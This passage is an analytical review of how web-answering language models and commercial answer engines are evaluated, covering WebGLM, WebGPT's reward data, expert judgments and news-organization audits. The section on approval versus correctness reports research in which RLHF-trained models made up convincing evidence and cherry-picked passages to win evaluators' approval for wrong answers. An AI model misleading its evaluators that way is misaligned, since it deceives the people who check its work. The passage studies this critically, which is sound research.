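WebGLM also chooses among several candidate answers, using a 6-billion-parameter scorer that serves the same purpose as WebGPT's reward model. Liu and colleagues trained the scorer on votes from online question-and-answer forums instead of paid comparisons.

A scorer trained on raw votes favored long answers. To reduce this bias, Liu and colleagues took questions with at least eight answers that had more than three votes each, cut longer answers to the median length and dropped those shorter than half the median. They then paired answers more than five places apart in the vote ranking, so that one was clearly more popular. This gave 249,000 pairs, more than ten times as many comparisons as OpenAI had.

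The votes are still a weak signal. On pairs of answers from the ELI5 test set, the scorer picked the more popular one 59.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its input is only the question and the answer, while WebGPT's reward model also receives the references, so the scorer can learn what forum readers like but cannot detect when a claim lacks support.

Human ratings of WebGLM with and without the scorer are consistent with this. The scorer raised correctness from 2.757 to 2.810, but the share of answers that relied only on their references fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. In one published example, the question is why soap removes almost everything from your hands except its own fragrance. The references explain how soap removes grease and germs but don't mention fragrance. With the scorer, WebGLM repeated this explanation at length, then added that fragrances stay because they "are not dirt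 and are not removed by rinsing". That is the only sentence that addresses the question, and it has no source. Without the scorer, WebGLM made up a different reason and attached a citation to it.

### Comparing WebGLM with WebGPT's published answers

Liu and colleagues could not run WebGPT, so they used the 272 questions on OpenAI's sample page, which included answers and references from both the 175B and 13B models. They ran WebGLM and Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, on the same questions. Fifteen people with master's-level education rated the results side by side.

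| | WebGPT 175B | WebGLM 10B | Perplexity | WebGPT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of references (0–3) | 2.512 | 1.980 | 1.652 | 1.782 |
| Correctness (0–3) | 2.889 | 2.810 | 2.321 | 2.102 |
| Citation accuracy (0–3) | 2.837 | 2.757 | 2.512 | 2.769 |
| Fluency (0–3) | 2.457 | 2.829 | 2.718 | 2.692 |
| Truthful | 97.5% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Preferred to human answer | 45% | 43% | 21% | 18% |

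Raters judged truthfulness from their own knowledge and left the rating blank if they weren't sure. A score of 99.8% therefore means that they almost never noticed anything false. This is a weaker test than looking the claims up, as DeepMind's researchers did for Sparrow.

The last row comes from a separate test on 200 of the questions. Liu and colleagues removed the citations, shuffled the four systems' answers with a human-written one, and asked evaluators to rank all five. The researchers concluded that WebGLM performs comparably to the much larger WebGPT model.

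With 200 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the two rates are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from WebGLM being 12 points worse to 8 points better. The test therefore can't show which system is better, or that they are equally good. Detecting a true gap of 2 points would take about 5,000 questions, but OpenAI published outputs for only 272, which limits the precision of any later comparison that relies on them.

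WebGLM's lead over the 13B WebGPT model is much clearer: 25 points, more than five times the standard error. The two models are similar in size, though WebGLM was trained on answers from a larger model.

### Which human answers WebGPT was up against

OpenAI reported that the 175B model had a win rate of 56% against its demonstrators and 69% against the top Reddit answers. In the WebGLM test, the same model beat human answers only 45% of the time. The difference depends partly on who wrote those human answers, which Liu and colleagues do not specify.

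Liu and colleagues could have taken the demonstrators' answers from OpenAI's page, as Xu, Li and Choi did with 100 of them for *Datasheet for Discourse Structure of Long-form Answers*, a study of how people organize long answers. If they did, WebGPT's 45% is 11 points lower than its score with OpenAI's raters. Sampling error in the 45% would not easily explain that gap, since its 95% interval runs from about 38% to 52%. The rating conditions could explain it, because OpenAI's raters saw references and put unsupported claims first among their criteria, while Liu and colleagues' evaluators saw neither references nor citations.

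But the two human answers printed in the WebGLM paper don't look like the demonstrators' work. One explains in 42 words why a film seems shorter the second time, ending with the claim that people "feel the time has become faster". The other explains LCD screens in similarly unidiomatic English. Neither visibly draws on a source or reads like a popular Reddit post. Most likely, Liu and colleagues had people write new answers for the test. In that case, OpenAI has no figure for a comparison with the same answers, and the 45% neither contradicts nor supports the 56%.

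WebGLM and WebGPT were compared against the same human answers, so who wrote them doesn't affect the comparison between the two systems. But the claim that WebGLM approaches "human-level" ability depends on how good those writers' answers were.

### A later search with fewer safeguards

WebGPT's answers date from 2021 and rely on the pages Bing returned then, while WebGLM searched Google more than a year later. If WebGLM found better pages for a question, the improvement might come from Google's search, or from a good explanation published in the meantime, rather than from WebGLM itself.

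The 272 questions come from ELI5, so the original Reddit answers were online for both systems. Nakano and colleagues blocked Reddit and pages with copied answers, but Liu and colleagues describe their retriever step by step without mentioning such a filter. Without one, a Google search could have led WebGLM to the thread where people had already answered the question.

One of the printed answers hints at this. Asked about watching something a second time, WebGLM answered that your mind breaks it into "intervals/milestones", and that a third viewing may be ruined because the second left nothing to discover. This reads like a summary of forum comments, whereas WebGPT's answer to the same question discusses theories about attention and dopamine. One example can't show how often this happened.

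Published questions also let later developers tune their systems on the test. Liu and colleagues seem to have used these same questions to compare formats for WebGLM's training prompts. The scores for the format they chose match those for WebGLM without its scorer in their component tests, where the full system's scores match the main evaluation. Any benefit was probably small, but WebGPT could not gain from such tuning because its answers were already fixed.

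### Separating the search from the writing

OpenAI's page included WebGPT's references, so Liu and colleagues gave the same references to WebGLM's writing model and to GPT-3, then had people rate the resulting answers alongside WebGPT's.

| Writer | Source of the references | Correctness (0–3) | Citation accuracy (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT 175B | WebGPT | 2.889 | 2.837 |
| WebGLM, without its scorer | WebGPT | 2.884 | 2.808 |
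| GPT-3 with a worked example | WebGPT | 2.883 | 2.726 |
| WebGLM, without its scorer | WebGLM | 2.757 | 2.723 |

With the same references, the three writers were almost equally correct. When WebGLM's writer used its own references, correctness fell by 0.127, equivalent to about one answer in eight dropping from perfect to slightly flawed. WebGPT's browsing therefore seems to have found better material than WebGLM's single search. WebGPT's references were also rated more relevant. The correctness scores are so close to the maximum of 3 that they may not show real differences between the writers.

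This test holds the date and search engine constant for the first three rows, which the ranking of finished answers could not do. It also helps with the credit assignment problem that Michaelov and colleagues raised about closed systems. Outsiders could replace WebGPT's writer because OpenAI had published the writer's inputs, but they would have needed the weights to keep the writer and replace the search.

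WebGLM clearly depends on its sources. Without references, its correctness score fell to 1.982 and the share of answers that raters considered truthful fell to 64.5%. Krishna and colleagues' system, by contrast, scored nearly the same with random passages as with retrieved ones. The tests differ, though, because WebGLM had always been given references in training.

Liu and colleagues also repeated OpenAI's TriviaQA test, which needs no human raters. They used a second model to extract short answers from WebGLM's text, and 70.8% were correct, compared with 69.5% for WebGPT. On questions that didn't overlap with the training set, WebGLM scored 49.3% and WebGPT 52.4%. WebGLM's extractor was trained on TriviaQA's training set, whereas OpenAI's was trained on only 256 of its questions, so some of WebGLM's overall lead may come from answers the extractor had memorized.

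### What has become harder to rebuild

WebCPM's public code sends its queries to the Bing API, so Microsoft's closure of that service affects it as much as it affects WebGPT's browser. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Microsoft announced the closure on May 12, 2025, and gave developers about 90 days' notice, and its recommended replacement costs 40% to 483% more.

The replacement would not work for either browser because developers and users cannot access the raw content it returns, according to Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing Search*. A newer product, Web IQ, returns data directly to developers, but Microsoft limits access and asks developers to apply.

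WebCPM's recordings include what the annotators saw at each step, so researchers can still train the search models and test each of them separately without Bing. But they can't repeat the full comparison with human answers under the original conditions.

The source of the questions has also closed. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5* marks the dataset as "defunct and no longer accessible" because Reddit changed the terms of its API. A user named Kamaljp reported that the download still worked, but a later reply shows the error message it now produces. Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, dates Reddit's announcement of the new terms to April 18, 2023. On May 1, Reddit cut off Pushshift, a service that collected its posts.

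Copies of the data still circulate. Archive Team lists a download of Reddit posts and comments from June 2005 to December 2022, which covers the whole period of ELI5's threads. An unofficial copy of Fan and colleagues' dataset on Hugging Face contains 272,634 training items, about as many as the threads they reported for their entire dataset. Anyone who uses the copy should therefore first check whether its training items include the original test questions.

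## What the released WebGPT comparisons show about human judgment

Besides sample answers, OpenAI released most of the comparisons in which its contractors had chosen between two answers. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether these contractors judged long answers as specialists would, and whether outsiders could train a model to predict their choices. The WebGPT team also sent Xu's group human evaluation data from its tests.

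### How specialists judged long answers

Xu and colleagues tried out 35 candidates from the freelancing site Upwork and kept 13, who specialized in seven fields. All had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and some work experience in it, for example as a teacher. They earned $3.25 per pair of answers, and each pair took 15 to 30 minutes, so these "experts" were qualified freelancers rather than leading researchers.

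Together the specialists made 260 judgments on 140 pairs of answers, none of which came from WebGPT. Reddit users had posted the questions between July and December 2021. In 65 pairs, both answers came from Reddit, one with many votes and one with fewer. The other 75 paired a highly voted Reddit answer with one from a version of GPT-3 that had no search engine and whose training data ended in June 2021.

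| Field | Specialists | Preferred GPT-3 to the Reddit answer | Agreement on all pairs (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | – |
| Technology | 1 | 60% | – |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 0.65 |

Xu and colleagues report an average of 61.8% in GPT-3's favor, with each field weighted equally. History had three specialists and more of these pairs than any other field. If every judgment counts equally, GPT-3 won about 78 of 145, or 54%. The human answers in history were also the longest, averaging 356 words.

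Fleiss' kappa measures how far raters' agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two options that each win about half the time, two people choosing at random agree on 50% of pairs. A kappa of 0.40 then means they agree on 70% of pairs, and 0.65 means about 83%. Xu and colleagues estimate that, across the fields, two specialists agreed 80% of the time. OpenAI's contractors agreed 73% of the time, but they could declare a tie and they judged different answers, so the gap doesn't show that specialists are more consistent.

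Two physics specialists disagreed over which answer better explained how a loudspeaker plays several frequencies at once. One rejected an answer that compared sound to ocean waves because the two are different kinds of wave. The other chose it because the analogy made it easier to understand. More expertise would not settle the disagreement, since both had noticed something real about the answer.

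### The reasons specialists and contractors gave

OpenAI let its contractors add a comment explaining their choice. Xu and colleagues took 50 of these comments at random, all comparing an answer from WebGPT's 175B model with a human answer, and 50 comments from their specialists comparing a GPT-3 answer with a human answer. They marked which qualities each comment mentioned and which had decided the choice.

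Specialists mentioned factuality in 36 comments and contractors in 20. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the specialists' comments and 6 of the contractors'. Contractors chose an answer for being concise or giving specific details more often than specialists did. Ease of understanding decided more choices than any other quality in both groups, and was decisive equally often in each.

Xu and colleagues conclude that specialists are better judges of factuality, but the counts are weak evidence for this. Counting how often people mention factuality doesn't measure how often they are right about it. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups judged different questions. They also judged different answers, and only the contractors had references to check them against. The specialists' form listed points to cover, including whether an answer dealt with every part of the question and whether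 it contained factual errors, so the form may have prompted some of their comments on those points. Specialists had to explain every choice and wrote 174 words on average, while the contractors' comments were optional and averaged 46. With 50 comments per group, chance could easily produce a difference of 12 to 6, though not one of 36 to 20.

Some individual comments are better evidence for the value of specialist knowledge. One Reddit answer implied that blood thinners help to dissolve clots, and a specialist pointed out that they can't break clots down. A specialist comparing two answers about why people go bald on top noticed that both left out genetics. OpenAI's contractors checked claims against the quoted passages, which would not have exposed either problem if the passages had the same error or gap.

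To separate expertise from everything else, a researcher would have to give both groups the same answers and the same form.

### Predicting the contractors' choices

OpenAI kept its reward model private, so Xu and colleagues built their own predictors from 17,598 of the comparisons between two model answers. They dropped the ties, which made up about a quarter, then trained on 9,153 of the remaining pairs and kept 1,923 for the final test.

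One predictor was Longformer, a small language model built to process long texts. It scores one answer at a time, as WebGPT's reward model does, and the researchers trained it both with and without the quoted passages. The other was a GPT-3 model of roughly 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned through OpenAI's API to compare both answers and pick the better one.

| Method | Matched the contractor's choice |
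|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 49% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 59% |
| Longformer without the quoted passages | 59% |
| Longformer with the quoted passages | 61% |

Predicting the preferred answer from word count alone achieves about two thirds of the best trained model's improvement over chance. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so only Longformer with the passages is clearly more accurate than word count.

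Xu and colleagues compare these scores with the 73% agreement between contractors, but that figure is only a rough upper limit because it counts a tie against a non-tie as half an agreement, while the test contains no ties. Suppose two contractors each declare ties a quarter of the time. If their ties are independent, they must agree on 85% of the pairs where neither declares a tie to reach 73% overall. If they always declare ties on the same pairs, they need to agree on only 64% of the remaining pairs.

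A predictor can also match contractors more often than they match each other, because both choices are noisy when two contractors are compared. If each contractor's choice is wrong 16% of the time, as in the earlier calculation about rater noise, a perfect predictor would match 84% of choices. On the same assumptions, Longformer's 61% match rate means it picks the better answer about 66% of the time.

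Nakano and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's parameters added about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the number of training comparisons added about 1.8. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter reward model is about ten doublings larger than Longformer, and going from 9,153 comparisons to 16,000 is a little under one doubling. Together, these increases would raise Longformer's accuracy from 61% to about 67%. This estimate extends a noisy trend to a model far smaller than any OpenAI tested, but several later reward models score in the same range.

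*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023) trained reward models on about 13,700 of the comparisons. The one built on BERT-Large, an older and fairly small language model, matched 66.6% of human choices, and the one built on the much larger Vicuna-7B matched 66.7%. Themis, the paper's own reward model, was also trained on other preference data and matched 69.5%. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built an open chat assistant, reports 59.3% and 61.1% for two of its reward models. UltraRM, from *UltraFeedback* (2023), matched 65.2% without training on WebGPT's comparisons.

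These scores can't be used to rank the models, because the dataset has no official test set and research groups can test on different pairs. Comparisons within a single paper are safer. In one paper, Vicuna-7B matched BERT-Large on WebGPT's comparisons but scored 8 points higher on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences between chatbot replies. Using a bigger model evidently didn't help predict the choices of WebGPT's raters. Those choices may be too noisy to predict much better, or may depend on checks that these models don't make. UltraRM's result also suggests that the models mostly learn general preferences about answers, which they can learn from other data, and little of OpenAI's detailed criteria.

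Anyone who tries to rebuild the private reward model from this data cannot tell from the accuracy score how closely their version resembles the original. Two models that each match 67% of the contractors' choices, but make unrelated mistakes, would agree with each other on only 56% of pairs. They would often pick different answers as the best of 64. Outsiders could measure the resemblance if OpenAI released the original model's scores for the same answers, but it has published only the contractors' ratings.

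### Why human answers won 61% of these pairs

The released WebGPT data includes 761 comparisons between a WebGPT answer and a demonstrator's answer. The demonstrator's answer won 61% of the 637 comparisons that were not ties. OpenAI, however, reports that contractors preferred the model's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

The two results appear to conflict mainly because Xu and colleagues pool answers from three WebGPT set-ups, as their appendix shows, while OpenAI's 56% is for its best model alone. The treatment of ties explains much less of the difference. Counting each of the 124 ties as half a win, as OpenAI does, lowers the human share from 61% to 59% and gives the models 41%.

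The 761 comparisons involve 254 human answers, almost exactly three comparisons for each, so each of the three set-ups probably supplied a third of the pairs. If one set-up was the best model, which scored 56%, the other two must have averaged about 33%. The 61% doesn't show that OpenAI's result failed to replicate, because it covers a mixture of models, while OpenAI's result is for the best one alone.

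Contractors could also rate coherence and factuality separately. They rated one answer as more coherent in 496 pairs, and chose the human answer in 70% of them. On factuality, which for these raters meant support from the references, they saw no difference in 441 of 590 pairs and favored the human answer in 52% of the other 149. The demonstrators' lead over the pooled models therefore seems to come more from clear writing than from better support.

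Contractors preferred the longer of two model answers 57% of the time, but when they compared a human answer with a model's for coherence, they preferred the shorter one 62% of the time.

### One overall score or several

Xu and colleagues conclude that computing an overall score for answer quality "is not meaningful". They recommend that evaluators separately rate qualities such as factuality, completeness and ease of understanding, because people who agree about each of these can still disagree about which answer is better.

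They also tested whether a model could use raters' written reasons. They took comments such as "Answer A is irrelevant", hid the letters, and had T5, an openly available language model, fill them in. The largest T5 model restored 76% of the letters in specialists' comments and 65% in contractors' comments. When the researchers swapped the two answers, its scores fell to 28% and 40%, so it was relating the comments to the answers. Written reasons therefore contain information that a model can use and that a vote alone lacks.

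Even with separate ratings, someone eventually has to weigh them against each other and choose. WebGPT shows the user one answer out of 64, a company releases one model out of several candidates, and reinforcement learning requires a single number to maximize.

Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for factuality and 0.5 for completeness, and answer B scores 0.7 and 0.8. A ranks higher only if factuality gets more than 60% of the weight. Raters who give only an overall vote each apply a weight that nobody else can inspect. If they rate the two qualities separately, the developer has to state the weight, and a reader who cares more about completeness can recalculate the ranking.

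OpenAI tried training its reward model on some separate ratings, but this did not clearly improve the model's accuracy. OpenAI measured accuracy by how well the model predicted the overall choice, so the experiment could not show whether a reward model that weighed factuality separately would select truer answers.

### When training raises approval but not correctness

An overall vote is riskier as a training target than as a test, because training can teach a model to do whatever wins votes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for the kind of preference training that WebGPT's developers tried.

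In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Wen and colleagues compared the models before and after reinforcement learning, using 35 evaluators for reading and 10 for programming.

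| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programming, passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

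Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. It also supported some of them with real fragments picked from the passage, much like the cherry-picking Nakano and colleagues feared. When Wen and colleagues based the reward on the true answers instead, correctness improved and the models' mistakes misled evaluators far less often.

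A later re-examination of the code casts doubt on the size of these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut each passage to about 480 tokens during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the resulting examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could not assess whether an answer was correct, and the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly.

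Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the reward model based on chatbot users' preferences. They gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments, where they had also found missing text.

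Wen and colleagues defended their design in the LessWrong version of the critique, replying that cutting long inputs is common in training software and that real evaluators often have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but object that this experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

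A reward model without access to the evidence can reward an argument only for how convincing it sounds. WebGPT's reward model could compare an answer with the quoted passages, but it could not detect whether those passages were a misleading selection.

### Language models as judges

Hiring specialists to judge every comparison is slow, so researchers increasingly ask language models to judge long answers. Xu and colleagues tried this with a later GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, after showing it two solved examples. The model chose the same answer as the specialists in about 40 of 49 pairs, and agreement ranged from 62% in physics to 100% in history. The test included only pairs on which all the specialists in a field agreed, which are presumably the easiest to judge.

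*LFQA-E* is a much harder test because it deliberately pairs answers of similar quality. It has 7,323 comparisons across 15 topics in English and Chinese. Annotators with relevant training compared each pair with a reference answer that experts had checked, looking mainly at factuality and completeness, and could declare a tie. Their kappa was about 0.65, as high as in the best field of Xu and colleagues' study, even though the pairs were close. Narrower criteria and a shared reference may have helped, but the annotators had also practiced until they reached 90% consistency on a trial set.

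None of the 17 automatic methods in the main test did as well as a separate group of human judges, who scored in the seventies. Auto-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained for evaluation, matched the annotators on 66.8% of the English comparisons but only 51.9% of the Chinese ones. OpenAI's o1-mini had the best average, with 62.9% in English and 58.9% in Chinese. Larger models were not always better, since the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 beat the 72-billion-parameter version in both languages.

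These judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the test doesn't show how accurately a current model would judge. But it does show a weakness worth checking for in newer models. When the annotators declared a tie, GPT-4o did too in only 9.2% of the English cases and 14.6% of the Chinese ones, and it was the best of the seven models compared. If a judge almost never declares a tie, even a slight preference for longer answers will lead it to rank the wordier of two equally good systems first.

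## Outside audits of commercial answer engines

Outsiders could compare WebGPT with other systems only on questions for which OpenAI had published WebGPT's answers. Commercial answer engines take new questions from anyone, so an auditor can choose the questions, save the answers and open the cited pages. The auditor still can't see what the engine searched for, which pages it read but did not cite, or exactly which version produced the answer.

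### Four engines in early 2023

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They collected the answers in February and March 2023. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which did not yet give in-text citations.

Each engine received 1,450 questions from 12 sources. Seven of these were subsets of Natural Questions, sorted by the kind of answer Wikipedia offers, with 100 questions from each. The other five supplied 150 each:

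- essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford
- debate questions that a GPT-3 model had written
- titles of WikiHow guides, reworded as search terms
- ELI5 questions from before July 2018
- new ELI5 questions, sent to the engines as soon as someone posted them

Auditors can ask the new ELI5 questions before anyone has answered them on the forum, so the answer engine has no forum answers to copy. OpenAI handled the same problem by blocking Reddit in WebGPT's browser, but an auditor can't block pages inside another company's product.

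The judges were 34 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a trial on five examples. They first rated each answer's fluency and usefulness with the citations hidden. Next they removed sentences that needed no citation, such as questions to the user. Then they opened the cited pages and judged whether these supported the remaining sentences. Judging an answer with citations took about four minutes.

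One person rated each answer, except for a sample of 250 that three people rated. Pairs of raters agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement and 86% of the time on usefulness. Agreement on usefulness was high partly because raters gave nearly every answer a good score, with an average of 4.5 out of 5.

### Computing citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of statements in an answer that their citations fully support:

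recall = fully supported statements / statements that need support

In this audit, each sentence counts as a statement, and every statement about the outside world needs support, even "The sky is blue." OpenAI's rules for WebGPT had exempted common knowledge. If a statement has several citations, raters consider them together.

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to:

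precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement on their own. P is the number that support part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together but no single one does.

Take an invented answer about why honey keeps for so long, with three statements and four citations:

| Statement | Cited page | What the page confirms | Support |
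|---|---|---|---|
| Honey contains little water and is acidic. | A | That it contains little water | Partial |
| (same statement) | B | That it is acidic | Partial |
| Bees add an enzyme that produces hydrogen peroxide. | C | All of it | Full |
| A sealed jar of honey lasts for 50 years. | D | That honey lasts for years, with no figure | Partial |

Pages A and B together support the first statement, and page C supports the second. The third lacks full support, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. For precision, F is 1 (page C) and P is 2 (pages A and B). Page D doesn't count, because nothing confirms the 50 years. Precision is therefore (1 + 2)/4, or 75%.

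The rule for partial support can lower precision when a source improves. If the engine replaces page B with a page that confirms both the low water content and the acidity, the new page fully supports the first statement. Page A then no longer counts, so precision falls to 2/4, or 50%, while recall stays at 67%.

An engine can do well on one measure and badly on the other. An engine that attaches 20 pages to every sentence may have high recall but low precision. If it instead writes ten sentences and supports only one, with a single good citation, it has 100% precision and 10% recall. As with GopherCite's quotations, neither measure shows whether a supported statement is true.

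### Accurate citations and useful answers

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

In early 2023, these engines backed about half of their sentences with citations. That average weights the four engines equally, and it rises to 65% without YouChat. NeevaAI's scores are harder to compare because it declined 22.7% of the questions, while the other engines answered almost all of them.

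The engine with the most accurate citations was rated least useful, and the engine with the least accurate citations was rated most useful. The correlation between citation precision and usefulness was −0.96. Liu, Zhang and Liang suspected that copying was the cause, since a sentence copied from a page matches that page even if it doesn't answer the question. Bing Chat followed its sources' wording most closely. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

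The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because the four engine averages in the table are enough to reproduce it. With only four data points, one unusual engine can change the result substantially, and the usefulness ratings span less than 0.3 points. The correlation also doesn't show that answers with worse citations seem more useful within a single engine, or how people react to citations, since the raters had not yet seen them when they rated usefulness.

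### News organizations as auditors

Several of the larger audits since then come from journalists, whose articles the engines cite. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight engines and published the results in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every engine an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They graded the replies to all 1,600 queries by hand.

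The engines answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Grok 3 cited addresses that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 replies.

The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its top three results. This makes the failures striking, but it also means the test can't fairly rank the engines against Google. Tracing an excerpt is an unusual request, as CJR acknowledged, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary questions. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied to a request for comment, and neither addressed the findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citations, and Microsoft said it respected publishers' instructions to web crawlers.

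In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested four assistants on ordinary news questions. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free version of each assistant in May and June 2025. The questions came from what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

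They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% |

The assistants differed little in accuracy, with significant errors in 18% to 22% of answers. In late May, some told users that Francis was still the pope, though he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Most of the differences between the assistants were in sourcing. Across all four, 31% of answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with 18% when Gemini is excluded.

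Part of Gemini's score may come from how the broadcasters phrased their questions. They began each one with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Evaluators noted that 54% of Gemini's answers used phrases like "according to" the broadcaster without giving a matching link. The EBU and BBC thought the request might have triggered this, and most users would not include one. The broadcasters also lifted their blocks on AI crawlers during the test, so the assistants could open articles that were normally closed to them.

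The judges were journalists at organizations with a stake in how assistants treat their journalism. Project teams rechecked every significant issue the judges reported, which would remove unfounded complaints but not catch errors the judges had missed.

Reuters asked the companies for comment, according to a story carried by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2025). The story also repeated the companies' earlier statements. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working on the problem of hallucinations, and Google had invited feedback on Gemini. Perplexity stated on its website that one of its research modes was 93.9% accurate.

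A test in August 2026 had a better result. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news stories, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines, according to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026). The AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests don't measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the European broadcasters had judged more than whether a chatbot rejects a false premise.

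### Google's AI Overviews before and after a model change

At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, before and after Google changed the underlying model. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the most complex questions went to Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers.

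*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a newspaper article that the *Miami Herald* republished, reported that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But more of the correct answers included claims that the cited sources didn't support.

That second finding relies on far fewer questions. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that Oumi's software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and downloaded the passages it cited. GPT-5 then compared the overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the passages. Oumi could do the full check for 1,609 questions in the second round, but for only 158 in both rounds:

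| Result for the 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The newspaper gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's breakdown they are shares of all 158 answers. Among correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large.

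HallOumi++ could have made mistakes. Webb describes a manual check of 25 accurate overviews that found few errors, but the sample was small. Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi++. The software compared claims with the cited passages rather than whole pages, so it may have counted a claim as unsupported when another paragraph on the page supported it.

Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Errors in the answer key could distort the accuracy figures but not the support figures, which don't use the key. Webb also points out that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about three points of each other.

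The objection about what people search for is stronger. Fewer good pages may cover obscure facts, so an engine may cite worse sources for SimpleQA questions than for everyday ones. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which analyzed 55,393 searches, put the fidelity of claims to their sources at about 89%, while Oumi found support for 67% of claims. The two audits used different questions and checks, so each figure could be right for its own questions.

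### Search, reading or writing

To find out whether WebGPT's advantage came from its search or its writing, WebGLM's developers gave other models WebGPT's published references. Auditors of a commercial engine usually have only the finished answer and its links, so very different faults can look the same.

Two errors reported in the newspaper's article show how far the links can help. One AI Overview stated that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year is 1986. Of its three sources, one gave no date, one was vague, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. The search seems to have found poor material. Another overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organization's own list, which includes him.

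In the second error, Gemini may have misread a good source, or the software may have passed it only part of the page, without Ma's name, which it needed to answer. Outsiders can't tell which happened because, as Webb explains, they can't know what text Gemini receives. Engineers at Google could find out from a record of the model's input, and would fix the two faults in different ways.

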